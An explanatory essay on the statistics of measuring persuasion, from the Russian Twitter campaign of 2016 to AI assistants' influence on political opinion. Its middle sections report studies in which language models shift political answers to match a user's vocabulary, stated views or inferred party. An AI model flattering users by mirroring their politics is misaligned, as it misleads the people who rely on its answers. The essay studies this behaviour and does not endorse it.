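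Subtracting the April answer removes differences between people that already existed in April. A lifelong Republican who rated the wall at 90 in both months contributes a change of zero, however many Russian posts arrived in between. But it doesn't remove the effects of other things that changed people's views during the campaign. b is the effect of the posts only if, without them, the views of people with high exposure would have changed by the same amount as everyone else's. Eady and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

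It could fail in either direction. Republicans may have rallied to their nominee over the summer, and because they also received most of the Russian posts, b would include some of that movement. This is confounding, in which a third factor drives both exposure and belief. But a respondent who was already at 100 in April had no room to move further, so b could also miss a real push towards Trump. Eady and colleagues therefore stress that nobody can confidently call the relationships they estimated causal.

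The study examined 18 outcomes: people's positions on the eight issues and on ideology, and how far apart they thought the two candidates stood on each of these nine. With two measures of exposure, that makes 36 estimates. Two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither pointed towards greater polarisation.

### Showing that an effect is small

By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. A non-significant result is compatible with a true effect of zero, but also with other values, some of which may be large. Researchers often forget these other values. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant test.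 *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero unless the entire population is measured.

Equivalence testing can show that an effect is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect worth caring about, say 0.2 standard deviations (SD) in either direction. The researcher then tests two hypotheses: that the true effect is +0.2 SD or more, and that it is −0.2 SD or less. If the data would be surprising under both, the researcher rejects both and concludes that the effect is between −0.2 and +0.2 SD.

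The same check is possible with a confidence interval, the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. If the whole 90% interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the effect passes the test. The interval is 90% and not the more familiar 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error at its own end. Lakens distinguishes four possible results, illustrated here with invented intervals:

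| 90% interval, in SD | Different from zero? | Smaller than 0.2 SD? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.06 to 0.10 | Not shown | Yes | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 0.03 to 0.13 | Yes | Yes | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| 0.15 to 0.45 | Yes | Not shown | There is an effect, and it may matter |
| −0.15 to 0.35 | Not shown | Not shown | The study cannot settle the question |

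A traditional test gives "not significant" for both the first row and the last, although the first is informative and the last is not.

The conclusion depends on where the researcher sets the bounds. In studies of back pain, a difference of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale is a sensible minimum because that is when patients start to say they feel slightly better. Political attitudes have no such natural threshold, though psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small.

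For 17 of the 18 outcomes, Eady and colleagues could reject a relationship larger than 0.2 SD. Their estimates were much closer to zero, at about 0.05 SD for issue positions and 0.06 SD for how far apart the candidates seemed. If answers about the border wall had a standard deviation of 30 points on the 100-point scale, 0.2 SD would be 6 points. The result is therefore good evidence that the posts didn't transform people's opinions, but weaker evidence against the kind of effect that professional persuasion usually has. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted advertisements on immigration and LGBTQ policy moved opinion by about 0.01 SD, a twentieth of the 0.2 SD bound.

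### The vote in Wisconsin

For voting, the researchers scored a person +1 for preferring Hillary Clinton in April and then voting for Trump, −1 for the reverse, and 0 for no change. They used the regression to predict these scores with people's actual exposure and with no exposure. The difference was −0.18 percentage points, a tiny shift away from Trump, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. The best estimate is that the posts did not help Trump, but the data are still compatible with a gain of three-quarters of a point.

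Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's lead in Wisconsin, which they put at 0.77 points. The top of the interval is almost exactly the same size, but each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so if 0.78% of voters switched, the margin would change by 1.56 points. However, the estimate applies only to Twitter users, about 21% of US adults. If they made up the same share of Wisconsin's voters, the statewide margin would have moved by about 0.33 points (1.56 × 0.21), less than half of Trump's lead. The posts therefore probably did not decide Wisconsin by directly persuading Twitter users, as long as the regression's assumption holds and the national sample is a fair guide to that state.

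Trump's narrowest win was in Michigan, not Wisconsin as stated in the paper. He led by 0.22 points in Michigan, 0.72 in Pennsylvania and 0.76 in Wisconsin, based on vote totals in the Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017). A shift of 0.33 points would have changed the result in Michigan. Clinton needed all three states to win the presidency, which would have required switching just under 39,000 of the 13.9 million votes cast there, in the right places. Tucker likewise told Hendrix that a tiny fraction of people changing their votes could have changed the outcome.

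### How many people a study needs

Effects that small are difficult to detect. Suppose a researcher randomly divides people into two groups of n, shows one group a message and compares the averages afterwards. Even if the message does nothing, the averages will differ a little by chance. The typical size of this difference, the standard error, is √(2/n) when the outcome is measured in standard deviations.

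For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the study would detect it only about half the time, because chance would push the estimate below the threshold as often as above it. Researchers usually want to detect a real effect 80% of the time, a probability that statisticians call power. This requires the true effect to be a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. For a true effect of d standard deviations, this gives:

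d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives n = 15.7/d², or about 16/d² people in each group. Lehr (1992) proposed this as a rule of thumb in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* also rearranges it to show that the smallest effect a study can reliably detect with n people per group is about 4/√n.

| True effect | Equivalent change in an evenly split vote | People needed in each group |
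|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 10 percentage points | about 400 |
| 0.05 SD | 2.5 percentage points | about 6,300 |
| 0.01 SD | 0.5 percentage points | about 157,000 |

The middle column is calculated from the standard deviation of a yes-or-no choice with half the people on each side, which is 50 percentage points. An effect of 0.01 SD is therefore half a percentage point. If even that small a share of all voters switched sides, the margin would change by a full point, more than Trump's lead in any of the three states. To detect an effect this small, a researcher would need over 300,000 people in total.

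Halving the size of the effect a study is designed to detect or rule out quadruples the number of people it needs. Researchers can reduce that number by measuring the outcome more precisely, for instance by asking several questions about the same attitude. Ruling out an effect takes slightly more people than detecting one of the same size. By Lakens's figures, a study needs 429 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out effects of 0.2 SD if the true effect is zero.

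### An earlier result that rested on 44 people

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, also used a survey designed for another purpose. In October 2017 and again in November, they had questioned the same 1,239 Republicans and Democrats, all of whom used Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter's data showed which of them had interacted with the Russian accounts, by liking or retweeting a post, following an account, or following someone who mentioned one of the accounts. The researchers found that these interactions had no significant effect on any of six outcomes, including changes in ratings of the opposing party, positions on policy and the number of political accounts a person followed.

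Although 19% of the sample had interacted with a Russian account at some time, the researchers excluded from the main analysis anyone who had done so before the first survey. This left 44 people who first interacted between the surveys and 1,106 who did not. For groups of unequal size, the smallest detectable effect is about 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), which here is 0.43 SD. Adding more unexposed people would barely lower that threshold, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the group of 44. The study could therefore have missed an effect twice as large as the one Eady and colleagues ruled out for most of their outcomes.

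The study's timing was also a problem, because the surveys took place a year after the election and only a month apart. By then Twitter had suspended many of the accounts, and the number active on a typical day had fallen from about 300 to 100. Bail and colleagues tried to make up for this with survey data from February 2016 to April 2018, which included 213 people who had interacted with the accounts at least once and 67 who had done so three or more times. They again found no significant effect, but the only outcome available for the whole period was a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. Someone could turn against Clinton, or decide to stay home on election day, without changing their answer on that scale.

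### Effects outside the two studies

Both studies cover only Twitter. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen content from the Russian campaign over two years, and neither study had matching data from Facebook. They also could not measure the effect of a troll's post that a newspaper quoted. The Russian effort also included hacking and leaking emails, which influenced the election, if at all, mainly through news coverage.

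*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) used a design that could detect some of these indirect routes. The Russian accounts posted 35% less on Russian public holidays, which have no obvious connection to American politics. On 15 such holidays before the election, the Republicans' implied chance of winning on PredictIt, an American betting market, was about one percentage point lower than on nearby days. If the agency's staff also posted less on Facebook and Instagram on those days, that difference would include the effect of those posts. But 15 holidays is a small sample, and betting prices reflect traders' expectations, which can change without any voter changing their mind. The campaign may have had effects that the surveys missed, but this finding doesn't show that it won votes.

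Neither survey study measured trust in elections as an outcome. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Tucker reasons that people who had heard for four years that a few Russians had swung an election might have found it easier to believe Trump's false claims of fraud in 2020. Tucker calls this speculation, and the study's data ended with the 2016 election. If it is right, the campaign could have damaged public trust even among people who never saw a Russian post, and comparing people with high and low exposure would not reveal that damage.

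Some readers nevertheless took the findings much further than the data allowed. The journalist Glenn Greenwald cited the 2023 study to argue that researchers and the press had misled the public about Russian interference. Tucker replied that the study assumes the interference took place and measures one part of its effect. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics had published Eady's warning that it would be a mistake to conclude that the rest of the campaign had no impact.

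### Reading null results about AI assistants

Suppose a company gives 1,000 people an AI assistant for a month, compares them with 1,000 people without one, and announces that the assistant had no significant effect on how they intend to vote. By the rule of thumb, the smallest effect such a study can reliably detect is 0.13 SD, or about 6 percentage points in an evenly split electorate. If the assistant moved 3% of people to one side, the study would miss it nearly three times in four. The announcement would be accurate, but it would be very weak evidence about whether the assistant could affect an election.

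The company should therefore publish the interval along with the result. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) does this for a related question, whether some political content reaches fewer people. It found no difference in reach. On its measure of effect size, it could rule out differences above about 0.5 for posts about Trump and for posts about Israel and Palestine, but not smaller ones. For posts about ICE, the US immigration agency, the interval ran from −0.67 to 0.73, which rules out very little. The same design did find a difference in engagement, which is evidence that it could detect an effect of that size. A study of AI assistants could include a similar check, for example by adding a group that talks to an assistant instructed to persuade.

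Besides the regression, the case against a large Russian effect rested on who received the posts. Most people received almost none, and the few who received many were already committed. Neither fact applies to AI assistants, which half of US adults use and a quarter use every day. A very small average effect would therefore apply to far more people, and could decide a close vote if it consistently favoured one side. A study that rules out only effects above 0.2 SD could easily miss an effect that small.

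## Why a change in opinion is hard to trace to an assistant

A large enough survey can detect a very small difference in opinion, but it cannot explain the difference. Suppose a poll finds that users of AI assistants favour rent control by three points more than non-users do. The assistants may have persuaded them. But users may have favoured rent control before they first used an assistant, or a housing crisis may have changed both their views and the assistants' answers. Surveying more people would not show which explanation is right, because each could produce the same three-point difference.

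### Users differed from non-users before they started

Selection occurs when people who receive a treatment already differ from those who do not. On average, chatbot users are younger and have higher incomes than non-users. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 41% of US adults in the lower income tier use chatbots, compared with 66% in the upper tier. Use is almost the same across parties, at 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats.

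The balance between parties helps, but age alone can create a misleading gap between users and non-users. Suppose half of all adults are under 50, and 63% of this younger half use chatbots, compared with a third of the older half. These proportions are close to Pew's. If 60% of younger people and 40% of older people favour rent control, and assistants have no effect on anyone's opinion, 53% of users will favour it and 47% of non-users will. The six-point gap exists because younger people make up 65% of users but only 36% of non-users.

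Researchers can compare users and non-users of the same age and income, but this does not remove differences that nobody recorded, such as curiosity or trust in technology. Surveying the same people repeatedly, as in the study of the Russian posts, does not help if users' opinions were already moving in a different direction from non-users'. Randomly assigning people to use an assistant or not deals with both problems.

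Even when access to an assistant is randomised, people choose what to ask. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month randomised trial, lists this among its limitations. If participants who ask about immigration become more hostile to it, their growing hostility may have prompted the questions. To measure the effect of the answers, a researcher would have to randomise them as well as the access.

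### When the user's opinion shapes the answer

In reverse causation, the supposed effect is really the cause. A researcher who reads 1,000 chat logs might find that the assistant and the user agreed in 800 of them, and conclude that the assistant had persuaded those users. The same logs would result if the assistant had adopted the views in the users' questions and nobody had changed their mind.

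Several 2026 studies tested whether models mirror their users in this way. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics in United States, British and Australian politics. In one test, they asked the same question in each side's vocabulary, for instance using "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The change of vocabulary moved the average answer 0.74 points on a five-point scale towards the side that uses the term. Questions with a politically loaded premise produced a gap of 1.14 points, although part of that may reflect models agreeing with the premise rather than changing their position on the policy.

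The vocabulary sometimes reversed which side a model supported. This happened in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. When models answered in their own words, as they do in ordinary use, reversals were rarer, at 9.8% for the open-weight models and 1.2% for the closed ones. The 9.8% is uncertain because other AI models scored the answers, and the figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the scorer.

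Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave nine of the models short biographies of the user, and got enough usable answers from eight. Answers to users described as liberal differed from answers to users described as conservative by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in 7,500 longer conversations, because real users rarely begin by describing themselves. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned view in small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On a scale from 0 (never legal) to 10 (always legal), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma took no position in any of its 900 answers. Anthropic's Claude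 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position regardless of the user's views. Whether an assistant mirrors its user's views therefore depends on the product and the topic, so researchers cannot assume that it does or does not.

How much an assistant mirrors a user also depends on what the user reveals. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models 450 policy dilemmas with the user's opinion, a label for the user's political group, both or neither. The models that moved most in response to a label tended to move least in response to an opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). One of them, Kimi K2.5, moved strongly towards the position it associated with the label but away from the user's stated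 opinion. No single correction for mirroring would therefore work across all these models.

Assistants can also adjust their answers more for one political group than for another. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. When the asker gave no information about themselves, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. One reason may be that the models were already answering as if the asker leaned left. On a sample of the questions, they picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time as the one an unidentified asker wanted to hear.

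Agreement in a chat log is therefore weak evidence that the assistant influenced the user, but it is not evidence against influence either. A user may become more certain of an opinion when the assistant repeats it and adds new arguments. These four studies tested models, not their effects on people. To tell whether the user influenced the assistant or the assistant influenced the user, a researcher can record users' views before the first message and then randomly assign the side the assistant takes. If users' views later move toward whichever side was assigned, the assistant influenced them, because their earlier views could not have determined its position.

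### When the news changes both

Public opinion and assistants' answers can shift together without either affecting the other, because both respond to the same events. If a large bank collapses on a Monday, support for banking regulation may rise by Friday, and assistants may become more favourable to regulation because the articles they find now mention the collapse. The polls and the answers would move together even if nobody had consulted an assistant. The link is strongest for breaking news, which happens after a model's training has ended. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) explains that chatbots have to search the live web to answer questions about such news.

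*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) used a design that can distinguish the effects of news from changes to the model. The study queried 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. Some questions had answers that should change as the campaign went on, such as which candidate voters trusted on an issue. Others had answers that should stay the same, such as what the debate on that issue had been before 2024. Eight of the models had no internet access, so news cannot explain any change in their answers to questions about the past.

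One sudden change in early October coincided with an update to GPT-4o. Another, on 3 September, affected several OpenAI and Anthropic models but not Google's, and the researchers could not explain it. Rival companies are unlikely to make the same change on the same day, so the software that sent the questions may have caused it.

This design explains changes in the answers, but it does not show whether the answers changed anybody's opinion. To test that, a researcher needs to compare people who were exposed to the same news but received different answers. Researchers can create such groups by randomly assigning people to different answers within the same week. A model update that reaches only some users may also create them.

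### Effects that reach non-users

Interference can happen in conversation, as when a user repeats an assistant's argument to a relative who has never used a chatbot. People also come across AI-written text without looking for it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined more than five million web pages and estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of the pages that automated crawlers can collect contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that about 9% of newly published newspaper articles were partly or fully AI-generated, and that few of them disclosed this to readers.

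These percentages overstate how much AI-written argument people read. Much of this text comes from small businesses and personal sites, and some is a person's own writing that a model has polished. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 11.6% on the few hundred most heavily linked websites and 27.5% on the least linked. But even modest interference distorts a comparison between users and non-users.

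Suppose that half the public uses assistants, that everybody would score 50 on some attitude without them, and that using one raises a person's score to 54. The result then depends on what happens to the other half:

| How non-users respond | Users' average | Non-users' average | Gap between the groups | True average effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do not change | 54 | 50 | 4 | 2 |
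| They move 1.5 points the same way | 54 | 51.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| They move the full 4 points | 54 | 54 | 0 | 4 |
| They move 1 point the other way | 54 | 49 | 5 | 1.5 |

In the second row, a researcher would see a gap of 2.5 points and might conclude that public opinion has moved by 1.25 points, since half the public uses assistants. The true figure is more than twice that. As the influence spreads from users to non-users, its effect on the public grows while the gap between the two groups shrinks. In the third row, assistants have changed everyone's opinion, and the comparison shows no gap. Non-users who react against what they hear make assistants look more influential than they are.

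When researchers randomly choose which individuals get an assistant, people in the two groups can still talk to one another, so the assistant may also influence people who don't have it. Researchers can instead randomise whole towns or schools, so that most of a person's contacts are in the same group. They can also give assistants to a quarter of the residents in some towns and three-quarters in others, then check whether residents without assistants change their opinions more in the towns where more people have them.

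Randomising by town greatly reduces precision because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. If each town has m participants and a fraction ρ of the variation in opinion lies between towns, the effective sample size is divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 100 towns of 1,000 participants and a ρ of only 1%, the 100,000 participants provide about as much precision as 9,100 independent ones. Randomising by town also doesn't control exposure to AI-written web pages, which people in every town can read.

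### No untouched comparison group

Chatbot users are hard to compare with non-users because many non-users are also exposed to AI. About half of US adults use no chatbot, but 60% of adults read AI search summaries. Even if every chatbot user is among those readers, at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot, and they make up more than a fifth of non-users. The other non-users can still come across AI-written text or talk to someone who uses an assistant.

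People who use no chatbot are also an unusual group. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten cite lack of interest as a major reason for not using one, and that 40% say they are not at all likely to use one in the next year. As more people start using assistants, the comparison group shrinks and more of it consists of people determined to avoid them, which makes selection bias worse.

A randomised trial has a similar difficulty, because its organisers can withhold one assistant from the control group but can't stop its members from using others. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes 600 to 900 participants in three groups. With 300 people per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference between groups of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. But if 80% of one group use an assistant and 50% of the control group use one anyway, the groups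 differ in exposure by only 30 percentage points. The trial could then reliably detect the effect of using an assistant only if it shifted opinions by at least about 0.77 standard deviations.

Comparing users of different assistants does not solve this problem if the assistants lean the same way. If three assistants each move their users two points to the left, the comparison will show no difference between the groups.

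Assistants do agree on some subjects. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) spent 30 days in September and October 2026 asking five chatbot configurations from three companies to rate the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions on the United States. All five gave positive average scores to the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to both Trump administrations. When two of them rated the same action on the same day, one called it beneficial and the other harmful only about 4% of the time. This agreement could reflect a shared bias or a shared reading of the evidence. Either way, comparing users of one assistant with users of another would not show whether the assistants had influenced opinion about these presidents.

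The agreement does not extend to every kind of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models leaned left on a Swiss political questionnaire but took mostly centrist positions on 48 referendums, and a model's questionnaire answers did not predict its referendum votes. The six systems that Timoneda tested behaved very differently on abortion. Researchers should therefore check that two assistants give different answers on a topic before comparing their users. To measure the effect of a shared lean, they need a comparison from outside the group of assistants that share it, such as a newspaper, a search engine with its AI features switched off, or an assistant they have instructed to answer differently.

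### Which part of the system tilted the answer

Even if researchers establish that an assistant's answers made people more favourable to rent control, they may still want to know why the answers leaned that way. The cause could lie in any of several layers:

| Layer | How it could tilt an answer about rent control | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text the model learned from contains more arguments in favour than against | Models trained on different text but otherwise alike |
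| Tuning | Human raters preferred answers that sympathised with tenants | The same model before and after tuning |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions favour one side | The same model with and without the instructions |
| Cited sources | A web search returns articles from a tenants' campaign | The same question with different search results |
| User | The question mentions "greedy landlords" | The same question in neutral words |

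Outsiders can easily vary the user's question, but usually only the developer has copies of a model from before and after tuning. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues could not identify which training stage produced the mirroring they found, and say that doing so would require comparing successive versions of a model from within the training process. Developers may also add filters that block a request or alter an answer before the user sees it. Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of this, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer.

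Fu and colleagues tested the effect of the system prompt by using it to give five models a political persona. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the persona explained about 25% of the variation in the positions the model took. But in all five models, it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion moved the answer. A developer who rewrites the system prompt to make a model more centrist may therefore do little to change how much it mirrors its users.

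Layers can also change while a study is running. Vasilyev asked Claude Sonnet 5 every day when its knowledge ended. It usually gave January 2026, but on six days it gave August 2026, and its ratings shifted on exactly those days. On five days in the week before Anthropic released a new version of another model, Claude Opus 5, the old version gave markedly more neutral ratings. Users saw little or no sign of these changes in the interface. A researcher who recorded only the product name would have treated different systems as one.

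### Inferring the most likely cause

When no comparison group is available, practitioners such as Masick settle for identifying the most likely cause, drawing on the evaluator Michael Scriven's "modus operandi" method. The investigator works out the chain of events each possible cause would normally produce, then looks for traces of those chains.

Tracing a belief to an assistant can work well when the belief has only one plausible source. If an assistant invents a tax rebate and hundreds of people phone the tax office to claim it, investigators can find the false answer, check that it came before the calls, and ask the callers where they heard of the rebate. A gradual rise in support for rent control is harder to trace because rents, news coverage, election campaigns and assistants could all have contributed, and none of them leaves distinctive evidence.

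The most likely main cause of a change in opinion can still have less than a 50% chance of being the right one. If an investigator gives news coverage a 40% chance of being the main cause, a party's campaign 35% and assistants 25%, then news coverage is the best guess but has a 60% chance of being wrong. Identifying the main cause also doesn't establish how much it or any other cause contributed. Rising rents might account for most of a six-point shift and assistants for one point, which can be enough to decide an election.

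A traceable phrase can strengthen the case. Suppose an assistant describes rent control in an unusual way, and the same words begin to appear in people's answers to open-ended survey questions. If this is five times as likely when assistants are the main cause as when they are not, the 25% probability rises to about 63%. But the factor of five is a guess and might be much too high. Visokay and colleagues point out that the patterns AI detectors look for also appear in human writing. The phrase may also have come from a newspaper that the assistant was quoting.

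Random assignment makes such a phrase more informative. A developer could randomly give half its users one neutral wording and the other half another, then check which wording appears in their friends' survey answers. This would help estimate interference by measuring how far an assistant's language spreads to non-users. To measure persuasion, the developer would have to vary the argument as well as the wording, which would mean experimenting on its users' political opinions.

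### Causing a shift and being responsible for it

A developer causes a change in opinion if the change would not have happened without its product, but its responsibility also depends on what it knew, intended and could have controlled. An assistant that correctly reports a fall in crime may cause thousands of people to stop supporting longer prison sentences, but few people would blame its developer for an accurate answer. A company that secretly instructs its assistant to favour one candidate, however, has done something wrong even if no voter changes their mind.

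Responsibility for a change in opinion is harder to assign when an assistant mirrors the user's views. If a user asks about "illegal immigrants", receives an answer that sympathizes with the view this wording suggests, and becomes more hostile to immigration, the shift may have required both the user's choice of words and the tuning that taught the model to agree. If both were necessary, the shift cannot be divided into a percentage caused by each. But the user could not have known that different wording would get a different answer, which the developer could have found out by testing.

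## What surveys of use, chat logs and audits can show about belief

Measuring public belief directly means asking representative samples the same questions for years, which is slow and expensive. Most figures about AI and public opinion come from cheaper sources: surveys of who uses chatbots, logs of what people typed, and tests of what models answer. Anyone who treats these as evidence of influence is using something easy to observe as a proxy for belief change. The Breakout Scale likewise uses the spread of a post as a proxy.

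### When a proxy is valid

Suppose a company adds an election button to its assistant, and a researcher wants to know whether the button changed people's support for a candidate. The researcher cannot survey the public, but can count how many people ask the assistant about politics. The effect on support has two parts:

effect on support = a × b + c

Here a is the change in the proxy that the button causes, b is the change in support that follows from each one-unit change in the proxy, and c is any effect of the button on support that does not pass through the proxy.

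Counting the political questions people ask an assistant measures, at best, how much the cause being studied changes the number of questions. That number is a valid proxy for belief change only if it affects belief and the cause has little effect on belief by any other route. The researcher also needs an estimate of how much the number of questions affects belief, usually from an earlier study, and that estimate has to hold in the new setting.

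Suppose the button raises the share of adults who ask political questions from 10% to 20%. If the new askers' support for the candidate rises by 2 points on a 100-point scale, average support among all adults rises by 0.2 points. But if the new askers only want to know where to vote and their opinions don't change, b is zero even though political use has doubled.

Opinion can also change without any change in the proxy. If an update makes the assistant's answers more favourable to one candidate, the same number of people may ask the same questions as before, and any effect on their support is in c.

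A correlation between the proxy and belief is not enough to establish b, because of confounding. An interest in politics, for example, may explain both frequent questions and firm opinions. Even a value of b from a good experiment may not apply to everyday use. Someone who has to discuss immigration with a chatbot for three minutes may react differently from someone who glances at a search summary while looking for something else.

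### Polls that disagree about political use

Two American polls in 2026 gave very different estimates of how many voters would consult a chatbot. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a February poll in which 39% of voters were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. In a May poll for Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), only 15% of 1,892 registered voters were very or somewhat likely to use one to learn about candidates. The 24-point gap is too large to be due to chance, since even a poll of 500 people has a margin of error of only about 4 points.

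The wording of the questions explains some of the gap between the February and May figures. The February question, as Metaxa and Engler describe it, covered elections as well as candidates, so a voter who expected to ask only about registration deadlines could say yes in February and no in May. But few people seem to limit themselves to such questions. In an October survey by Pew Research Center, 76% of those who used chatbots for election information had looked up candidates' positions. If the February respondents had similar plans, about 30% of them expected to ask about candidates, which is still twice the May figure.

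The May poll also asked about chatbots alongside news articles, friends, candidates' websites and social media. More than half of respondents expected to use each of those other four sources, and a chatbot may seem a less likely choice next to such familiar options. The polling firm, Change Research, recruited people through online advertisements and text messages, which may attract a different mix of voters than other methods do.

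Figures from three more 2026 polls span an even wider range. The polls are Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), one that the newsletter Anchor Change ran with the Rainey Center, and the October survey, which Van Green (2026) describes for Pew in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*.

| Month | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result | Source |
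|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Voters | Being likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections | 39% | Metaxa and Engler |
| March | 1,000 adults | Using chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 56% never do, which leaves 44% | Verasight |
| May | 1,892 registered voters | Being likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% | Caucus AI |
| May | Voters | Ever having used AI tools to learn about politics or to decide as a voter | 9% | Anchor Change |
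| October | 5,273 adults | Using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections | 8% | Van Green |

Some of these figures are compatible, because a person can use chatbots to follow politics without asking about the midterms, and people who say they are likely to do something may not do it. The 44% and the 9% are harder to reconcile, because both questions were about politics in general. Verasight's results cover specific activities, such as checking something seen online (24%) or learning about a current issue (23%). People who have asked ChatGPT whether a rumour is true may not think of that as using AI to learn about politics unless a pollster mentions fact-checking.

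Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, names fake respondents as one of the year's problems for pollsters. Polls that anyone can join through an advertisement are probably more vulnerable to them than Pew's panel, whose members Pew selects at random.

### Why self-reported use is a poor measure of exposure

People don't reliably report their own exposure to AI, as two surveys from the same week of February 2026 illustrate. Pew Research Center found that about half of US adults use chatbots, and that ChatGPT was well ahead of its rivals. In Echelon Insights' *February 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 78% of likely voters said they use "artificial intelligence" at least rarely, and of these, more had used Google's Gemini in the past week (57%) than ChatGPT (53%). The surveys covered different populations, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.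 Some people may have counted the AI summaries in Google's search results as Gemini.

Other people read those summaries but would tell a pollster that they never use a chatbot. In the May poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. Nobody outside Google knows how many of their searches would return an AI summary. Some searchers may read only the summary. Lieb (2025) reports in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that people who saw a summary in March 2025 were less likely to click through to a website than people who did not. Google may show summaries more often for simple questions that need no further reading, so the summaries may not be the reason for the difference.

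Even a perfect count of users would not show what the assistant told them, but the October survey gives some idea of what they wanted. Of those using chatbots for election information, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, according to the Fingerlakes1.com report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The 40%, equal to about 3% of all adults, is uncertain because it comes from only 427 people and has a margin of error of 5.7 points.

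The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the mayoral run-off and asked Claude how to do it. Claude recommended voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate. If Taylor followed the advice, Claude may have changed a vote without changing any political attitude, because Taylor had already decided whom to oppose. A usage survey would record only that Taylor had used a chatbot for election information.

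### What the logs of Grok and Perplexity show

Logs do not depend on people's memories. Most conversations with assistants are private, but on X, formerly Twitter, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok or Perplexity's bot under a post and ask whether the post is true. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected all 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of all interactions with the bots, which implies a total of about 22 million.

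The number of requests depends on what counts as one. Indicator's article on the same project gives a figure of almost 1.4 million and notes that some requests are jokes. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used an AI model to sort a random sample of 169,137 exchanges in many languages by purpose. They classified 17.8% as attempts to verify a claim, more than twice the share that Renault and colleagues found.

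Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok to check facts were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the opposite was true of people who asked Perplexity. A survey finding that Grok's users were more conservative than Perplexity's would therefore not show that Grok had influenced them. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

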